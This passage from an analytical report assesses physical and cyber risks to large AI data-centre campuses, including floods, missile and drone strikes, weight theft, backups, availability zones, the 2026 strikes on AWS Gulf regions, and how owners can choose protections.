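| Flood that closes the site for 120 days | 1% | $576 million | $5.8 million |
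| Military strike that closes the site for two years | 0.01% to 1% | $3.5 billion | $0.35 million to $35 million |
| Theft of the weights by a state | Rated high | No lost computing time | Valued separately |

Routine faults, which take up about 8 per cent of the campus's time before restarts, cost far more each year than anything else.

The strike ranks above the flood if its annual probability is more than about 0.16 per cent. The campus, missile and damage are the same at both ends of the range, so the ranking depends entirely on a guess about world politics. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict such events slightly worse than chance. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some forecasters consistently did much better than chance, but mostly on questions about the next year or so, not on rare wars.

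The flood estimate is uncertain too. The National Research Council says that errors by a factor of three to ten are not uncommon even in mature risk assessments. If the chance of the flood could be three times higher or lower, its expected loss could be between $1.9 million and $17 million. The owner should therefore record the flood and the strike as unranked relative to each other, and not average the strike's range into one figure that appears to rank them.

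Many organisations would use a risk matrix, a coloured grid of frequency against severity, instead of dollars. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether these grids improve decisions. One of his examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. A matrix based on a US military standard would probably rate the small leak medium and the large one high, but the small leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week. A matrix could likewise give routine faults on the campus a low rating because each one costs only about $8,200.

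The Defense Department's Joint Risk Analysis Methodology has a similar weakness. According to *Danger Zone*, one part of the department scores probability and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two scores. In its examples, the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole scores 1 for consequence and the attacks of 11 September 2001 score 3, although they killed more than 170 times as many people. A minor event with the highest probability and an existential one with the lowest would both score 4.

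### Steady losses and ruin

Expected losses also don't show how a cost is spread over time. With about 17,500 independent faults a year, the annual total would typically vary by less than 1 per cent through chance alone. The owner can therefore plan for a loss of about $143 million every year and include it in the price of training.

In most years the owner would lose nothing to strikes, but a single strike would cost $3.5 billion, plus $3.2 billion to rebuild. An owner that could absorb a loss of $1 billion would survive the flood, but a strike would bankrupt it, even if the expected annual loss from strikes were only $0.35 million. Over 15 years, the chance of at least one strike is 0.15 per cent at the bottom of the range and 14 per cent at the top. The owner can judge its chance of survival better from those figures than from an annual average.

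*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) contrasts two measures of danger. The first multiplies each consequence by its probability and adds the results. The second, common in the study of adversaries, counts only the worst consequence. Under the second measure, the strike would rank first among the campus's risks even if its probability were one in a billion.

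*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* accuses US officials of this kind of "probability neglect". It calculates that the extra security spending after September 2001 would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to pay for itself. The campus owner can avoid both mistakes by ranking survivable risks by expected loss and separately listing those that could bankrupt it, each with its range of probabilities.

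### Testing the finished register

The register above is missing rows for criminals who stop the pumps for ransom, AI agents that idle the cluster, and poisoned training data. To find missing threat sources, the owner can check each asset in the inventory against every type of source, including AI agents. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) likewise generates threat scenarios from the characteristics of the asset instead of from a list of known enemies. A narrow definition of a threat can exclude whole groups of attackers. For its grants, FEMA counted only foreign terrorists and those they inspired, so domestic terrorism did not affect the scores.

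Risk scores can look more precise than they are. The National Research Council describes an index for part of Chicago in which higher scores meant lower vulnerability. The score rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after hypothetical security improvements, and the index's designers presented this as a 31.06 per cent fall in vulnerability. If each score could be wrong by 20 per cent, the true scores might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after, and vulnerability would have risen. The owner should vary each input within its plausible range and check whether the ranking of risks changes. Another team should also be able to reach a similar ranking from the same evidence. Experts finding the results plausible is not a sufficient test. The developers of one Homeland Security tool relied on it and adjusted the tool whenever its results seemed counterintuitive, which could have removed correct but surprising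 answers.

The table probably counts some risks twice. The 1.7 per cent chance of a serious failure comes from a survey of outages with many causes, and some of those outages may have begun with storms or floods, which have their own rows. To check for overlap, the owner can try assigning a sample of past incidents to rows. If an incident fits two rows, the owner should merge the rows or define them more narrowly.

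Rows can also share a cause, such as a hurricane that both floods the halls and stops fuel deliveries. Treating these rows as independent would understate the chance of ruin. Shared causes also make a ranked list a poor guide to spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that when the benefits of measures are correlated, choosing them in order of priority may not give the best set. For example, a larger fuel tank and an on-site gas power station might each prevent the $0.7 million storm loss, but buying both would not save $1.4 million.

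Ratings go out of date at different speeds, so each row needs a date, the reasons for the estimate and a list of events that would trigger a review, such as the outbreak of war. The National Research Council found no formal criteria of this kind when it asked Homeland Security staff how they updated their attack scenarios. Even a current rating is of little use if nobody acts on it. Since 2022, the Department of Defense has aimed to make a final decision on each risk within a year of the on-site assessment.

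A register's numbers can be correct even when they leave out harm to outsiders, which makes this omission the easiest to miss. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey estimated the physical damage that an attack would do to its own facilities but not the wider social disruption. The National Research Council considered this reasonable for the authority's managers but inadequate for judging the real risk. The campus's register has the same gap, because it gives no cost for the strain on the grid if the site suddenly disconnects. The owner should add a column for harm to others, even if some entries can only be descriptions.

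## Choosing protections against accidents, attacks or both

Some protections limit losses whatever the cause, while others work only against accidents or only against attacks. Because the chance of an attack is so uncertain, the safest purchases are protections that would pay for themselves even if nobody attacked.

### Protections that work whatever the cause

A spare transformer protects against both accidents and attacks. Large transformers can take years to replace. Suppose the loss of one would idle half the campus for a year, and a spare would cut this to three weeks. The spare would then save 344 days at $2.4 million a day, or $826 million. If the chance of losing the transformer is 0.3 per cent a year from accidents and 0.2 per cent from attacks, the spare is worth $4.1 million a year. If the chance of an attack is zero, it is still worth $2.5 million a year. The owner should store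 the spare well away from the original, so that one fire or one gunman cannot ruin both.

Off-site backups are cheaper still. If a full checkpoint of the campus's model takes up 14 terabytes, a link of 100 gigabits a second could copy it to a distant site in about 19 minutes. If the campus sent one copy after another, a fire that destroyed it would erase less than 40 minutes of training, worth about $130,000. Without an off-site copy, a fire on the last day of a ninety-day run would destroy $432 million of work. But every copy gives thieves another target. An owner who followed the draft SL5 standard and moved checkpoints on encrypted drives, say once a week, could lose about $34 million of training instead.

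Operators also need to rehearse switching to a backup. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few opportunities to practise moving to another facility. It was only after drones had damaged three of its sites that AWS advised its Gulf customers to exercise their disaster recovery plans, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Stopping the whole example campus for a four-hour rehearsal would cost $800,000. Testing one hall while the others kept running would cost $40,000, but it would miss problems that appear only at full size, such as the slow reconnections Meta found on 98,000 GPUs.

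### Protections aimed at one kind of threat

Duplicate power feeds protect against accidents such as a fallen tree, which is unlikely to hit both lines. A saboteur who knows where the lines run can cut both, although doing so takes more work and more time in the open. The American Security Project notes that a completely fault-tolerant data centre needs two of everything, including the AI hardware, which would double the $3.2 billion cost of the example campus. Most owners would duplicate pumps and switchgear and accept the loss of some chips.

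Fault screening has a similar limit. Meta's repeated test jobs expose chips that make random errors, but someone who knew the test could design a chip to pass it and misbehave later.

Vetting, fences and guards can stop a thief or a saboteur but not a flood. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Egypt Independent that operators had concentrated on cyberattacks rather than drones or missiles. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences for data centres by 2030, which is 0.4 per cent of the extra $500 billion it recommends for computing. The $2 billion estimate is rough because it is based on a property adviser's guide to data-centre prices.

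Secrecy costs little but is hard to maintain for a large building. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site of Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi whose exact location was not public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location, which is near an air base that hosts US troops (*The Straits Times*, "UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say"). An owner has a better chance of hiding details, such as which substation feeds which hall or where the spare transformer is.

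### What availability zones assume

Cloud companies sell availability zones as protection against the loss of a site. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, zones in the same region are up to 100 kilometres apart, have independent power and network connections, and do not share generators or cooling equipment. AWS designs them so that a single power failure, water cut, broken cable, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood should not affect two zones at once, but it does not include attacks in this list.

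Zones have to be fairly close together because many customers store each change in two of them before treating it as saved. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through glass fibre and back, so if two zones were that far apart, each change would have to wait at least that long. DatacenterDynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions* quotes an AWS executive, Peter DeSantis, as saying that extra distance brings "diminishing returns" after a handful of miles. That is reasonable for fires and tornadoes, but a drone that has flown several hundred kilometres to reach one zone can probably reach the next.

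Shared software can also make zones fail together. According to AWS's *Zonal services*, rented servers and similar services fail independently in each zone, and AWS updates different zones at different times. But DynamoDB serves a whole region, so one bug disrupted the entire northern Virginia region in October 2025.

### Two sites and one attacker

Suppose a company has two sites, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of closing because of an accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that both sites close in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year that an attacker strikes, and 60 per cent of attacks hit both sites, this adds 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.3 percentage points, thirty times the accidental figure.

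The gap between accidents and attacks is even wider if the company needs only one site open at any time. Two accidents in the same year may come months apart, whereas an attacker can hit both sites on the same night. If each accident closes a site for 30 days, the closures have only about a 16 per cent chance of overlapping, so accidents would leave the company with no site in about 0.0016 per cent of years.

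Engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, the share of one site's failures that also affect the other. If *p* is the yearly chance of an accidental closure at each site and *β* is the beta factor, the chance of losing both is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1 per cent and *β* at 5 per cent, this comes to about 0.06 per cent, six times the figure for independent accidents. Even a few failures from shared causes, such as storms or software updates, therefore add more risk than coincidence does.

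A third site would cut the chance of losing everything to independent accidents from 0.01 to 0.0001 per cent, but it would add little protection against an enemy who could reach all three. Moving the second site out of the enemy's range would help much more. If only 5 per cent of attacks then hit both sites, the chance of losing both to an attack would fall from 0.3 to 0.025 per cent a year.

### What happened to customers in the Gulf

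The Iranian strikes on AWS tested these assumptions. Abuwasel concludes that standard redundancy failed because several zones went down together. The strikes hit two of the three UAE zones directly and indirectly disrupted some services in the third.

Customers' losses depended mainly on where they kept copies. The table uses AWS's September updates, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

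| Where the customer had copies | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| One zone only | Permanent loss in one zone; AWS still working on recovery in the other two | Permanent loss if not moved before April |
| Several zones in the region | Depended on which zones; possible long loss of access | Permanent loss if not moved before April |
| Another region | Could restart from the distant copy | Could restart from the distant copy |

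After the first zone in Bahrain failed, customers there had about a month to move their data before the second failed, but UAE customers with data in the two damaged zones had no such time.

Repairs were too slow for customers to rely on instead of a distant copy. On 30 April, AWS said recovery in the UAE would take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Abuwasel adds that many affected companies had little business in the Middle East and had not known that their work ran there. A company that does not know where its work runs cannot judge whether it needs a copy elsewhere.

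### Laws that require data to stay in one country

Some data centre customers cannot freely store copies abroad. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires banks to keep their master records, including all confidential data, in the UAE at all times. Banks can share customers' confidential data outside the country, including by storing copies there, only if the central bank approves in advance and the customer consents in writing.

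Such rules exist because regulators want access to a bank's records, and because a foreign court might order a cloud company to hand them over. Article 6 also directs banks to consider how political changes could affect a supplier abroad, but in March 2026 the danger was in the banks' own country.

After the Iran strikes, the UAE's central bank gave banks short-term permission to move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). No other Gulf country had made a similar change by 10 March. Permission given after an attack helps only if the data is still accessible. About a week before Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data move to cloud servers.

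*Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) discusses a possible compromise, the data embassy, which stores one country's data in another under an agreement that keeps the data under the first country's legal control. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg for years. This protects against a flood or a missile at home, but it relies on the host honouring the agreement during a crisis. A bank would also need computers and encryption keys outside the country to serve its customers from the copy.

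### Where safety and security conflict

A protection against one threat can make another worse. Locked doors keep intruders away from the racks but can trap technicians in a fire, so fire rules generally require that people can get out without a key. But if an alarm unlocks every door, an intruder can set it off to get in. The usual solution is a door that stays locked from the outside, always opens from the inside and sounds an alarm when opened. Firefighters still need a way in, and so do fire inspectors. The Daejeon data centre had turned inspectors away.

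Some of the information needed for public safety would also help a saboteur. Firefighters need to know where the batteries are, and grid companies need to know when a campus will disconnect. Publishing these details would make them available to attackers, but withholding them from everyone could leave grid planners to be surprised again, as they were in Virginia in 2024. The owner can give full details to named officials and publish only what neighbours need, such as which chemicals are on the site and what to do in a fire.

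Dispersal slows training because the sites have to exchange results at every step. Suppose the owner splits the example campus into two sites, and each must send two terabytes to the other per step. At ten terabits a second, this takes 1.6 seconds. If the sites cannot train during the exchange, a 20-second step becomes 21.6 seconds, and the campus loses 7.4 per cent of its output, worth about $130 million a year. At one terabit a second, the exchange takes 16 seconds and the loss rises to 44 per cent. Software can hide part of the delay by sending some results while the chips calculate others. Even so, running a separate job at each site would be cheaper, if the owner's work can be divided that way.

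Security teams want to install a software patch before attackers use the weakness it fixes, while operations teams want to test it first because a faulty patch can itself stop the machines. The owner of the example campus could update one hall on the first day, three on the second and the other sixteen on the third. If the training job can run without the first hall, a bad patch there costs $240,000 a day instead of $4.8 million. However, sixteen halls would remain exposed for two extra days. If attackers are already using the weakness, the owner may reasonably update every hall at once, or disconnect the exposed systems until the test is finished.

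### Burial, dispersal, air defence and relocation

The UAE is considering all these methods except moving abroad. Its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, led by the Emirati company G42, was to cover 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

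The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is due to continue on its original site with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the revised plan was to approval or how it would affect the cost and timetable. The entries below are therefore judgements about the methods in general.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Attacks it addresses | Main weakness |
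|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | High, paid during construction | Years, and impractical for most existing halls | Drones, gunfire and some missiles | Power lines and cooling equipment remain exposed |
| Dispersal | High for training, lower for serving | Years for new sites | Attacks on any single place | An enemy may reach every site |
| Air defence | High, and continues every year | Months or years | Drones and missiles | A large attack can overwhelm it |
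| Relocation abroad | Low for data, very high for a campus | Hours to weeks for data, years for a campus | Attackers who cannot reach the new country | The new country may have other enemies |

None of these physical measures stops a hacker, and only relocation and dispersal offer much help with a regional flood.

Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* expects building underground to add to the cost of an already expensive project. If burial added 10 per cent, or $320 million, to the cost of the example campus, it would not pay for itself at a 0.3 per cent annual chance of a strike costing $5 billion. Expected losses from strikes over 15 years would be $225 million, less than the cost of burial even if it stopped every strike. At a 5 per cent annual chance, which might be realistic for a site close to a war, burial would pay for itself in under two years. However,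 a buried campus would still have to release 180 MW of heat, and an attacker could hit the cooling equipment on the surface. Officials in the UAE are considering mountain sites only for the most sensitive data, such as military data.

Spreading the project across the UAE would leave every site within Iran's range, but it would force Iran to use more weapons, and no single substation or water supply would serve the whole project. A few drones could not destroy 26 square kilometres of buildings, but they might disable equipment that many of them depend on.

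Air defence is weakest against large numbers of drones. If interceptors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through is 88 per cent. Jamming may not affect drones that navigate without radio signals. Data centres also compete with other sites for protection. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* says they rank below oil refineries and desalination plants, but it gives no source for the ranking.

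Companies have moved data out of the Gulf much faster than they have moved construction projects. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects there has generally continued, despite some delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs. In Bloomberg's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026), an adviser to data-centre operators says local investors are undeterred while some international ones are waiting. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the UAE campus, had still not signed a lease in September.

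Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, opposes moving AI work out of the region. The argument for staying is good where a site already has power and chips, because a replacement could take years. It is weaker for the only copy of a customer's data, which can be moved over a network. Investors can also wait for better evidence before they build, but a customer who waits for a second strike may lose all their data.

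### Who pays and who may stop a drone

Data-centre owners mostly decide how much physical security to buy, and in April 2026 the Trump administration had given no sign that it wanted new requirements, according to Bloomberg Government. Customers usually pay for their own copies in other regions. Abuwasel notes that Amazon's shares rose about 3 per cent after the strikes, and that analysts expected customers to spend more on such copies. AWS suspended billing in the UAE, so it also bore part of the loss. But a cloud company that earns money from a second region has less reason to protect the first from attack, unless customers can easily leave.

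Taxpayers normally pay for national air defence. They may object to paying to protect a private company's chips, though they also use banks and hospitals that rely on those chips. The American Security Project wants the United States to designate AI data centres as a separate sector of critical infrastructure, with federal security standards and an agency responsible for coordinating a response. This would clarify who is in charge but would not by itself fund interceptors.

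A data centre owner that buys anti-drone equipment might not be allowed to use it. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, and damaging one can be a federal crime. Private jamming is also illegal. Congress has authorised certain federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, to disable drones in specified circumstances, and in December 2025 it gave trained state and local police a limited power to do so. Private guards have no such power, but they can watch for drones with cameras and radar. Intercepting a drone's radio signals may break other laws.

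The guards on the example campus would therefore have to call the police and get people under cover. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers the last five kilometres in two minutes. That is enough time to save a checkpoint on the campus, but sending one to another site takes 19 minutes, so a safe copy must already be stored there.
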